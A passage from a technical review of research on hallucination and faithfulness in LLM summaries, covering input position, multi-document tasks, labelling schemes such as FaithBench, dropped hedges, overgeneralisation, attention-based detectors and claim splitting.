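The content in the middle might be harder to summarise, so Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents. They ranked the parts of each input by importance, measured by similarity to a reference summary, and put the most important parts first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o summarised the reordered inputs, and the table gives the summaries' average faithfulness scores out of 100.

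| Collection | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News (MultiNews) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Science (MultiXScience) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 documents (SummHay) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important content in two collections and the best place in two others. With 100 documents, the end was by far the best place. Wan and colleagues note that the middle position changed scores the most on average, by 4.3 points, but that average includes both rises and falls. The experiment shows that order matters, sometimes a great deal, but not that the middle is always the worst place.

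Wan and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested the effect of length. They had the models summarise one document, then two, and so on. For the scientific and medical papers, faithfulness fell as the input grew and then began to recover. For news, it rose steadily for most models. They suggest that beyond a certain length, a model starts to concentrate on the last documents. The scoring may also contribute to the recovery, because a sentence keeps its best score from any document, so each added document gives it another chance of a match.

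MiniCheck is unreliable on long sources. Its balanced accuracy against human labels averaged only 63 percent. However, it scored each document separately, so document order couldn't affect its scores. A GPT-4o judge also showed similar trends on a small subset.

Position does not seem to be the whole problem, because dividing the work into smaller steps did not help. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each document and merge the results, and also had it update one running summary document by document. Both methods produced less faithful summaries than a plain request. The running summary tended to stay with the first document or switch to the last. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or the end worked moderately well, but the model often failed to follow an instruction to focus on the middle.

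### Several documents and missing topics

Summarising several documents adds a difficulty, because the model may have to work out which points they share. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested five models on sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. The documents were artificial, averaged about 750 words, and each had a known list of points. The models had to list what the documents contained on one topic. GPT-4o-mini then compared each item with the known points, and any item without a match counted as a hallucination.

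Average rates reached 45 percent for news and 75 percent for conversations. These figures cannot be compared with the 30 percent that Niu and colleagues found for news summaries, because they measure the share of items and use a much broader definition. An item could fail for being off topic, repeating another item or being too general to be informative, even if the documents fully supported it.

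Belem and colleagues checked more than 700 items by hand and sorted the faulty ones by type. Most of the faulty items in the news sets were uninformative or didn't follow the instructions. Fabrications, which contradicted the documents or had no basis in them, made up about 2 percent of the errors across all the models, and at most 9 percent for any one model. The hand check covered only sets of two documents, so it can't show whether fabrication becomes more common in sets of ten.

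Adding documents had little effect on the overall rates. Four models' rates changed by no more than about five points between two documents and ten, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by up to ten points. But the share of relevant points that the models included fell substantially as the number of documents grew.

When the models had to report only points that appeared in more than one document, their lists became shorter, but the average hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In the hand-checked news sample, around 60 percent of the errors on this task were points that only one document contained. Such an error would mislead a reader who wants to know what several reports agree on, even though one of the documents supports it.

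A request can also presuppose something that isn't in the source. Belem and colleagues gave models 250 sets of documents and asked for a summary of a related topic that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary about 79 percent of the time for conversations, and GPT-4o did so up to 44 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable, but wrote one for 29 percent of the news sets. Most models were more likely to make this mistake when they had more documents.

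This cause applies equally to answers, since a model may also invent something when asked a question about a topic the source doesn't mention. An ordinary request to summarise a document doesn't carry this risk, because there is always something to summarise. A narrower request does, such as one to summarise what a set of hotel reviews says about the location when no guest has mentioned it.

### Compression and flawed training examples

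A summariser has to shorten and reword its source, and either step can change the meaning. In the Norbridge summary, rewording turned "could" into "will", and joining two facts produced a "because" that the report doesn't contain. Belem and colleagues found that models also presented one person's opinion as a general view, or narrowed a statement about banks and government agencies to a single bank. Such distortions made up 9 to 37 percent of the errors in their sample, depending on the model and the instructions, and every model produced more of them than fabrications.

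Niu and colleagues call a related fault "subtle conflict", in which a model replaces a term with one that has different implications or severity. But in their data, additions were more common than conflicts of any kind. Compression is a better explanation for lost qualifiers and false links than for wholly new facts, so it can't be the main source of the errors their annotators marked.

The lengths of the summaries and answers also suggest that compression is not the main cause of the errors. Models cut the CNN/Daily Mail articles to about a fifth of their length, while the answers were about half as long as the passages they were based on. If compression were the main cause, the summaries should have been clearly worse, but the two error rates were almost equal. Other differences between the tasks may have hidden an effect. A more direct test would be to have one model summarise the same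 articles at several lengths and compare the errors per claim.

Before large language models, the training examples were another likely cause. Developers trained summarisation systems on articles paired with human-written summaries, and the training favoured output that resembled the human version. In the XSum collection, the human summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the system is given only the text that follows. Any detail that appears only in the opening sentence is therefore missing from the source.

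Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in about three quarters of the human-written summaries they examined from XSum, including the one that added "2016" to the story about the London mayoral election. A system trained on such pairs of articles and summaries gets no indication that the year came from outside the article. It learns that a good summary of an election story often contains a year, and it supplies one. The systems in that study hallucinated in more than 70 percent of their summaries.

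This history explains the very high rates in old datasets better than it explains the errors of later models. Chuang and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning it on XSum's reference summaries, and it failed almost equally often on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail articles. If it had learned a habit from XSum's references, the gap would probably have been larger. Developers can still pass on the same fault by training a model on summaries or answers that go beyond their source text.

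### Attention to the source

Errors are also more common towards the end of an output. Niu and colleagues found this in news summaries and answers, but not in the business overviews, where many errors about the features of a business came in the first half. Belem and colleagues found that items late in a list were less accurate than earlier ones. Accuracy improved over the first three items, however, because models often opened with a broad remark that matched no specific point.

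Models may add or distort things because they rely more on their own words and less on the source as they write. Summaries also tend to end with a different kind of content. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, often finished with a lesson, which makes a claim that goes beyond the documents more likely.

Chuang and colleagues looked inside the model for evidence of the first explanation. Before a language model writes each new token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the calculation. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. For each head, Chuang and colleagues calculated a "lookback ratio", which compares the weight on the source with the weight on the model's own text.

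Suppose the source has *N* tokens and the model is about to write token number *t*, so it has already written *t* − 1. The calculation has three steps:

*S* = total weight on the source tokens ÷ *N*

*W* = total weight on the tokens already written ÷ (*t* − 1)

lookback ratio = *S* ÷ (*S* + *W*)

*S* and *W* are averages per token. A ratio of 0.5 means the average source token gets as much weight as the average token of the model's own text, and a lower ratio means it gets less. Suppose the source has 1,000 tokens and the model has written 100. If a head puts 80 percent of its weight on the source and 20 percent on the new text, *S* is 0.0008, *W* is 0.002 and the ratio is about 0.29. If the split changes to 60 and 40 percent, the ratio falls to about 0.13.

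The detector built on these ratios averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and multiplies each of the 1,024 averages by a learned weight. It then converts the sum into a probability that the stretch is faithful. Chuang and colleagues learned the weights from outputs in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinations.

They then tested whether a detector trained on one task worked on the other. A detector trained on answers, given one faithful and one hallucinated stretch from a summary, scored the faithful one higher about 85 percent of the time. A detector trained on summaries did the same for answers 82 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Both results fell to 66 percent when the detector had to judge fixed chunks of eight tokens without knowing where the marked stretches began and ended. Still, much the same pattern of attention accompanies errors in both tasks, which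 suggests that the errors share a mechanism.

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide the model's writing. At each step, Llama-2-7B produced eight candidate chunks of eight tokens and continued from the one the detector scored as most faithful. In one XSum summary, the model had originally included a sum of $100m that was not in the article, and the detector gave low scores to the chunks that contained it.

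On 1,000 XSum articles, this method cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414, about 19 percent, although the detector was trained only on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. It also raised the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 71.2 to 74.2 percent.

This test shows that attention carries useful information about errors, but it doesn't show that low attention to the source causes them. The method doesn't change how the model distributes its attention. It only chooses between chunks the model has already produced, which any good detector could do. A text-only detector from Vectara, trained on about 731,000 examples, cut the number of hallucinated summaries to 410. But when Chuang and colleagues trained a text-only detector on the same small set of examples as their own, the number of hallucinated summaries rose. A detector therefore seems to need very little data to learn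 to spot errors from attention.

For some attention heads, more attention to the source went with more faithful text, but for others it went with more hallucination. The pattern is therefore more complicated than a model attending too little to its source. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the second group of heads keeps the text consistent with itself, and so has to attend to what the model has already written. A detector using only the 100 most important heads of either kind performed much worse than one using all the heads. To test whether attention causes the errors, researchers would have to change the attention weights directly and see whether the errors changed. Chuang and colleagues mention intervening in attention as future work, mainly because it could be faster than sampling eight candidates.

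If a model's attention does drift from the source towards the text it has already written, long outputs should be affected most. Near the end of a summary, the model has written a hundred words or more, while a model that answers a question with a date has written almost nothing. A long answer would have the same problem as a summary.

### Memory and the source

A model may also add facts that it learned in training. Niu and colleagues separately labelled unsupported details that might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the source didn't name, or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They still counted these as hallucinations, partly because a model's stored knowledge can be out of date. Such an addition doesn't prove that the model remembered a fact, since it may have learned only that most restaurants take cards.

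Summaries of the older CNN/Daily Mail articles had a slightly higher error rate than summaries of recent news. Memory might explain the difference, because models could have seen the older stories in training but not those published afterwards. But the older articles were also longer, and Niu and colleagues prefer that explanation.

What a model learned in training could interfere with its use of the source more in question answering than in summarisation. The model may have learned a complete answer to a common question, and that answer may conflict with the passage it is given. It is less likely to have learned a complete summary of a particular document.

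Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, offer indirect evidence for such a difference. They had small models read a source together with another model's output, and recorded what happened in each layer of the small models. They then looked for the layer where attention to the source best separated faithful outputs from hallucinated ones. The table gives that layer's position as a percentage of the small model's total depth. Text passes through the layers in order, so a higher percentage means a later stage of processing.

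| Reader model | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 79% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 32% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 81% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 45% |

In all five readers, the best layer for answers was deeper than the best layer for summaries. Singh and colleagues conjecture that answering involves a conflict between the source and memorised facts, which the model resolves only in its deep feed-forward layers, the parts they associate with stored knowledge. On this view, checking a summary depends more on matching its wording to the source, which a model can do in earlier layers.

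The results for summaries vary too much to support a precise account. The best layer ranges from 16 to 67 percent of a model's depth, and it differs widely between two models from the LLaMA family. Singh and colleagues think the larger one matches wording earlier because it has more attention heads in each layer, but they didn't test this.

The layers that Singh and colleagues measured belong to the model that reads the output, not the one that wrote it, so they show where an error becomes detectable, not where it arose. Singh and colleagues also cut their training sources to 1,200 characters, or roughly 200 words. In one of their datasets, the collection by Niu and colleagues, a cut of that size removes more than two thirds of an average CNN/Daily Mail article but leaves most of the passages for an average question. The cut could therefore remove the text that supports a true statement in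 a summary, which may explain some of the difference between the tasks.

Singh and colleagues used the strength of the feed-forward layers' output as a rough measure of how much a reader draws on stored knowledge. In a separate set of tests, with sources of about 3,000 characters, the relation between this measure and hallucination reversed in all seven readers they tried. They believe that longer sources lead a model to rely more on what it reads and less on what it remembers. If the same is true when a model writes, memory should cause fewer errors in summaries of long documents than in answers from a short passage. Researchers could test this by changing facts in sources of different lengths and counting how often a model reverts to the version it learned in training.

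## Deciding what counts as an error in a summary

A summary has no single reference to match, so a checker first has to decide what counts as an error, and that decision can change the result greatly. In one collection of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 48 percent if harmless additions and debatable wording are excused, and 83 percent if they count. Counting them also lowers its rank among ten models from joint third to seventh.

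### How FaithBench labels borderline cases

Those figures come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 750 summaries labelled by human annotators. Bao and colleagues took the summaries from Vectara's old leaderboard. Each source passage had ten summaries, one from each of ten models. To select difficult cases, they ran five detectors (three trained classifiers, plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges) and kept only passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport, which left 75 passages.

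Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans and explained their choices. At least two of them read each summary. They had three labels:

- *Unwanted* spans contradict the passage, or add something that is neither in it, inferable from it, nor true.
- *Benign* spans go beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs them up and a reader would accept them. An example is "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden".
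- *Questionable* spans are ones that people could reasonably disagree about, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.

Each summary received the most serious label given to any of its spans, with "unwanted" the most serious and "benign" the least. The table shows the resulting rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
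|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |

GPT-4o does best if only unwanted spans count as errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo does best if all three labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls so far under the broader count because benign additions were the worst fault in 21 percent of its summaries. Someone who welcomes background information might prefer those summaries.

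The annotators found the labels hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for telling "unwanted" from fully consistent summaries, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate label.

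Two published examples show how similar additions can be labelled differently. One summary added that *Finding Dory* is a film, which the passage did not state, and this was labelled benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020. Its summary called them cases "of the disease", and this was labelled unwanted. Both additions are easy to infer, and a different team could well have given them the same label.

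### Detector scores on disputed summaries

Bao and colleagues also tested detectors against these labels, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. RAGAS, a tool that splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to check them, had the best balanced accuracy at 62.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 61.2 percent with a simple prompt, GPT-4o 56.2 percent, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 55.3 percent. Most detectors were too lenient. For nine of the 13, more than 70 percent of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector labelled consistent.

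These scores don't show how well the detectors would do on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries that detectors disagreed about. If five detectors split three to two, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on that summary cannot exceed 60 percent. Four of the five detectors used for the selection also appear in the results, with balanced accuracies between 51 and 56 percent when GPT-4o is given the simple prompt. The four best scores came from systems that weren't used directly in the selection, which may have given them an advantage.

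Suppose a detector correctly judges 95 percent of clear summaries and 60 percent of disputed ones. If one summary in ten is disputed, its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, but it would score 60 percent on a test made up only of disputed summaries. Selecting disputed summaries also distorts the models' hallucination rates, because it leaves out the many summaries that every detector would correctly pass. Bao and colleagues warn that both sets of results hold only for difficult cases. The collection is more useful for seeing where detectors and people make mistakes than for estimating how often they do.

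### True additions from outside the source

Even if the population given in the Norbridge summary, 9,000, is right, Niu and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, though they would add the label "implicit true", which they use for details that may be true. This strict rule matches common practice, since systems that supply a model with documents usually instruct it not to add facts of its own.

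The "possibly true" label covers 846 of the 2,927 hallucinated spans in answers (29 percent), but only 175 of the 2,072 in summaries (8 percent). The strict rule, which counts these spans as errors, gives 49 hallucinated spans per 100 answers and 37 per 100 summaries. A more lenient rule that leaves them out gives 35 and 34. The lenient rule therefore removes nearly all of the difference between the two tasks, at least when counting spans.

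Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, argue that the labels "benign" and "questionable" are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. They reused documents from FaithBench, added summaries by newer models, and created a separate label for sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. Annotators who used this label had to cite a reliable web page as proof. For example, one document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would see this as a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look up what the jacket means.

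Of the 2,044 sentences in the collection, about 15 percent were unfaithful and another 9 percent depended on outside knowledge. For GPT-5, 6 percent were unfaithful and 16 percent were uncertain, meaning that they depended on outside knowledge or, in a few cases, were ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate per sentence could therefore be 6 percent or 22 percent, depending on whether uncertain sentences count as errors.

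Some evaluations ask a judge to decide whether a claim in a summary is true as well as whether it is in the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested whether language models can do both. A judge can identify an addition from the source alone, but needs world knowledge to tell whether it is true.

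Qi and colleagues built their test by inserting descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into correct news summaries. For a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, they wrote one version that calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, and another that calls it "a city in America". The 1,336 summaries are divided roughly equally between true additions, false additions and no addition, and the judge has to classify each one.

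Random guessing gave an overall F1 score of 0.32. GPT-4o scored 0.46 with a plain prompt. Its best score, 0.50, came when it first searched the article and then looked up whatever was missing. True additions were the main difficulty. In 19 of the 30 GPT-4o mistakes that Qi and colleagues examined, the model reported no hallucination because it relied on what it had learned in training or treated the added fact as coming from the article. The two-step search corrected 11 of the 19.

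Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in their detectors, which mostly classed sentences that needed outside knowledge as faithful. A person applying a strict rule can flag the addition without knowing where Belfast is, but a judge model that has this information tends to accept the addition. Qi and colleagues' additions all have the same artificial form, a description placed after a name, so the scores may not apply to additions that models make themselves.

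### Reasonable inferences

Inferences vary in how firmly the source supports them. The Norbridge report says that the council had planned to vote on 3 March and will now vote on 17 March. Stating in a summary that the vote was delayed by two weeks is not an error under any of these definitions, because the delay can be calculated from the two dates.

"The plan is controversial" is harder to judge. One councillor questioned the cost and two clubs worried about the summer, but nobody in the report calls the plan controversial. Bao and colleagues treat a similar case as benign. A passage says that 23 percent of a university's students are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations, and the summary calls the student body diverse. Niu and colleagues are stricter and count inferred details and insights as a subtle kind of baseless information. In one of their examples,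 a recipe says to stir in onions and the model writes "cooked onions". Ding and colleagues accept only what the document logically implies, so they would call the statement about the Norbridge plan fabricated unless outside knowledge confirmed it.

### Dropped hedges

The change from "could" to "will" in the Norbridge summary is an error under almost any definition. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the source says people believed the Earth was flat and the summary says it was flat. They label this change "unwanted". Ding and colleagues give judge models the general rule that a summary may be weaker or less certain than its source, but not stronger or more certain.

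Language models often make this kind of change. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause. When the models paraphrased scientific findings, between 38 and 64 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, according to a judge model. When they rewrote the findings as newspaper reporting, the figure reached 75 percent for one model. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. None of these tasks was summarisation, which might produce more such changes because it also shortens the text.

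People often disagree about whether a summary has changed how certain a claim sounds. When Belem, Wu and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs of sentences, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). A checker can make the decision easier by looking for particular words, such as "may", "suggests" and "according to", instead of relying on an overall impression.

Checkers need a separate rule for when a summary may leave out who said something. Ding and colleagues let a summary state the content of a quotation as fact if the document gives a clear source for it, but not if the source is anonymous. The Norbridge engineer has a profession but no name, so two checkers could disagree about whether a summary may leave out "an engineer told the meeting".

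### Widened generalisations

A summary can also apply a finding to more people or situations than its source does. In Norbridge, one resident asked about the café, but a summary that said "Residents asked about the café" would imply that several did. Bao and colleagues label such a change unwanted, as when "Penguins cannot fly" becomes "No birds can fly".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this fault on a large scale. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

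- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

A third researcher separately coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95.

The medical abstracts allow the widest comparison between models. Of the 100 originals, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that contained one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

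| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude generalise more often. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about the reason. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

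The researchers also compared three systems' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Generalised conclusions were about as common in the experts' summaries as in the original articles, but the odds of one were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one, so this does not mean that the models' summaries contained them five times as often. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, five times the odds would mean that about 77 percent of the models' summaries did.

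Peters and Chin-Yee code summaries by their wording, and some of the changes they catch matter much more than others. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which any reasonable rule would count as an error. Another abstract said that drinking coffee "did not" result in significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not", which many readers would accept. The researchers did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they acknowledge that generalising is often a proper part of science. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to widen the findings.

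Judge models may be poor at catching this fault. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated statements about whole categories more highly than laypeople or scientists did.

### True statements that mislead

A summary can give a false impression even when every claim in it is faithful to the source. Here is another summary of the Norbridge meeting: "Councillor Joan Bell questioned the cost of the pool repairs. An engineer said they could close the pool for six months. Two swimming clubs asked the council to keep it open over the summer." The report supports all three sentences. But the summary leaves out Reyes's defence of the plan and her assurance about the café, so a reader might think nobody at the meeting spoke in favour.

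Under a definition that works claim by claim, an omission cannot count as a hallucination. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no span to inspect. Their method instead changes one fact in the source and uses a language model to measure how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably does not depend on that fact. The result also varies with the wording, so it is only a clue to coverage.

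*Faithful by Design* (2026) treats selective reporting as one of six aspects of faithfulness, and scores summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3 on each. In 51 cases that one annotator scored, selective reporting averaged 2.71, close to fully faithful, while unsupported claims averaged 1.55.

Selection and emphasis change a summary's tone or framing often enough to matter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the tone of product reviews and news interviews with that of their summaries. Most models changed the tone, such as from neutral to negative, in 14.5 to 16 percent of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news articles and found that their summaries often framed events through selective emphasis more than human-written ones did. The human summaries were not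 neutral either, and any summary has to leave something out, so a checker needs to judge whether an omission would change what the reader concludes.

The next table applies three sets of definitions to statements about the Norbridge meeting.

| Content of the summary | Niu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbridge has 9,000 people (if true) | Hallucination, possibly true | Benign | Needs outside knowledge |
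| The vote is two weeks late | Supported | Consistent | Supported |
| The plan is controversial | Hallucination | Benign | Fabricated |
| The repairs "will" close the pool | Hallucination | Unwanted | Fabricated |
| "Residents" asked about the café | Hallucination | Unwanted | Fabricated |
| Only the objections to the plan | Supported | Consistent | Supported |

### Strict and lenient rules

The definitions agree that dropped hedges and widened claims are errors. Strict and lenient rules differ mostly on whether true additions and likely inferences also count.

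Checkers can apply a strict rule more consistently because they need only the source. Niu and colleagues' annotators, for example, agreed on 91.8 percent of responses. Since 43 percent of responses contained a hallucination, two people labelling at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Allowing for this, the annotators' agreement was about 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bao and colleagues' annotators reached 0.75 on their clearest labels, although they had harder summaries to check. Even with a strict rule, annotators can disagree about which words are at fault. In Niu and colleagues' study, agreement on the exact spans was only 78.8 percent.

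A strict rule is also safer. Someone who reads that Norbridge has 9,000 people will assume the figure came from the report, and cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one. This matters most when the reader will quote the summary or act on it.

One argument for leniency is that users often value the knowledge and reasoning a model adds, as Bao and colleagues note. A summary that explains an abbreviation or supplies a first name may be more useful than one that does not, but a strict count gives these additions the same weight as a reversed finding. Strictness also has a practical limit, because readers need some background knowledge to understand any text, and they don't all have the same background, as the green jacket example shows.

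But allowing a summary to add true facts that aren't in the source takes more work, since somebody has to check each one. It also leaves more room for dispute. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) flagged 344 of 1,749 items in fact-checking benchmarks as possibly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

A checker can keep most of the advantages of both by applying the strict rule and counting additions separately. Readers can then include or exclude the additions, which they cannot do with a single combined rate.

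### A rule to write down before starting

A checker could use this rule:

1. Pass a claim if a careful reader would accept it from the source alone, using only ordinary language and arithmetic.
2. If a claim needs outside knowledge, mark it as an addition, whether or not it is true, and count additions separately.
3. Fail a claim that is more certain or more general than the source. Pass one that is more cautious.
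4. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and only one would pass, mark it as unclear.
5. List any omission that would change the reader's conclusion, but keep it out of the hallucination rate.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six ready-made questions about certainty in summaries. One is whether the summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests", and another is whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

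Under this rule, the original Norbridge summary has three errors ("She", "will" and "because") and one addition, the town's population. The missing date of the new vote goes on the list of omissions if the reader needs to know when to attend.

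## Splitting a summary into claims without losing what links them

A short-form answer does not need splitting, because it makes a single claim when read with its question. The answer "17 March", for example, means that Norbridge council will vote on the pool plan on 17 March. A summary has no question to complete its sentences, and one sentence can contain several claims, so the checker has to split the summary first. Careless splitting can hide errors in how statements are connected, such as "She" and "because", which are two of the three errors in the Norbridge summary.

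### Units of checking

The unit can be anything from the whole summary to an atomic fact, a short statement that conveys one piece of information.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | Keeps every link between sentences | One small error is easy to miss, and the verdict doesn't locate it |
| Sentence | Easy to identify, with no rewriting | May hold several claims or depend on its neighbours |
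| Fixed-length segment | Keeps every check short | A cut can fall in the middle of a thought |
| Atomic fact | Shows exactly what is wrong | Loses context and links |

Pagnoni and colleagues first had people rate whole summaries on a scale. The ratings didn't show where an error was, and raters agreed less often than when judging individual sentences. The researchers then had annotators judge each sentence within the full summary, so that they could still notice errors spanning several sentences. With this method, 91 percent of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual.

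Sentences can still be too coarse a unit to check. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found smaller unsupported claims within some sentences that human annotators had passed. They also found that sentence-splitting programs sometimes leave fragments that nobody can judge.

Atomic facts have the opposite problem, because there is no obvious point to stop dividing. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. The sentence splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further, into claims such as "California exists".

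Different methods split the same text into different numbers of claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. If two claims are wrong either way, the error rate is about 10 percent with the first method and 6 percent with the second. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only when the same method was used to split the text.

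### Whether splitting helps a detector

In *KnowHalu*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that splits each summary into segments of at most 30 words. For each segment, a language model writes questions, searches the source for relevant passages and judges whether they support the segment. If any segment fails this check, the detector classes the whole summary as hallucinated. The test used 500 news articles from the HaluEval collection, each with a correct summary and a hallucinated one written by ChatGPT, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

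With the small open model Starling-7B as judge, KnowHalu reached 67.3 percent accuracy, compared with 56.5 percent when the same model judged the whole summary from a simple prompt. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 62.3 to 68.5 percent. These gains can't be attributed to segmentation alone, because KnowHalu also adds the questions and the search, and combines verdicts from two versions of the evidence.

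Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) repeated the test in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* and also replaced KnowHalu's judge with HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard. The table shows their results for the version of KnowHalu that presents its evidence as plain text.

| Task and method | Hallucinated outputs caught | Faithful outputs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
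| Summaries, HHEM alone | 32.2% | 79.4% | 55.8% |
| Summaries, HHEM with KnowHalu's segments and search | 54.4% | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Summaries, KnowHalu with its own judge | 68.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Answers, HHEM alone | 67.2% | 86.6% | 76.9% |
| Answers, HHEM with KnowHalu's questions and search | 54.1% | 93.3% | 73.7% |

HHEM alone gives the whole summary one score, which stays high if most of the sentences are correct. Checking each segment separately caught 22 more of every 100 hallucinated summaries, but also wrongly flagged about 10 more of every 100 faithful ones. For answers, which were already short, KnowHalu's extra steps lowered accuracy. They also took about eight hours, while HHEM alone took ten minutes.

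Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five judge models check HaluEval's summaries sentence by sentence. In 14 percent of the summaries labelled faithful, all five flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer examined 27 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 24 were unfaithful.

Zhong and Litman (2025) tested splitting more directly in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*. They ran MiniCheck, the small detector that Wan and colleagues used, on whole summaries, and then on each sentence separately, averaging the scores. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one. It is given here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. Across five collections with mostly long documents, the average AUC rose from 55.8 to 68.0 when MiniCheck worked by sentence. For CNN/Daily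 Mail summaries, which average fewer than three sentences, AUC fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.0.

Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of splitting. On XSum, the score rose from 75.0 to 79.6 although nearly every summary is a single sentence, with almost nothing to split. Something else must have differed between the two runs, but a 4.6-point effect would explain less than half of the gain on the long documents.

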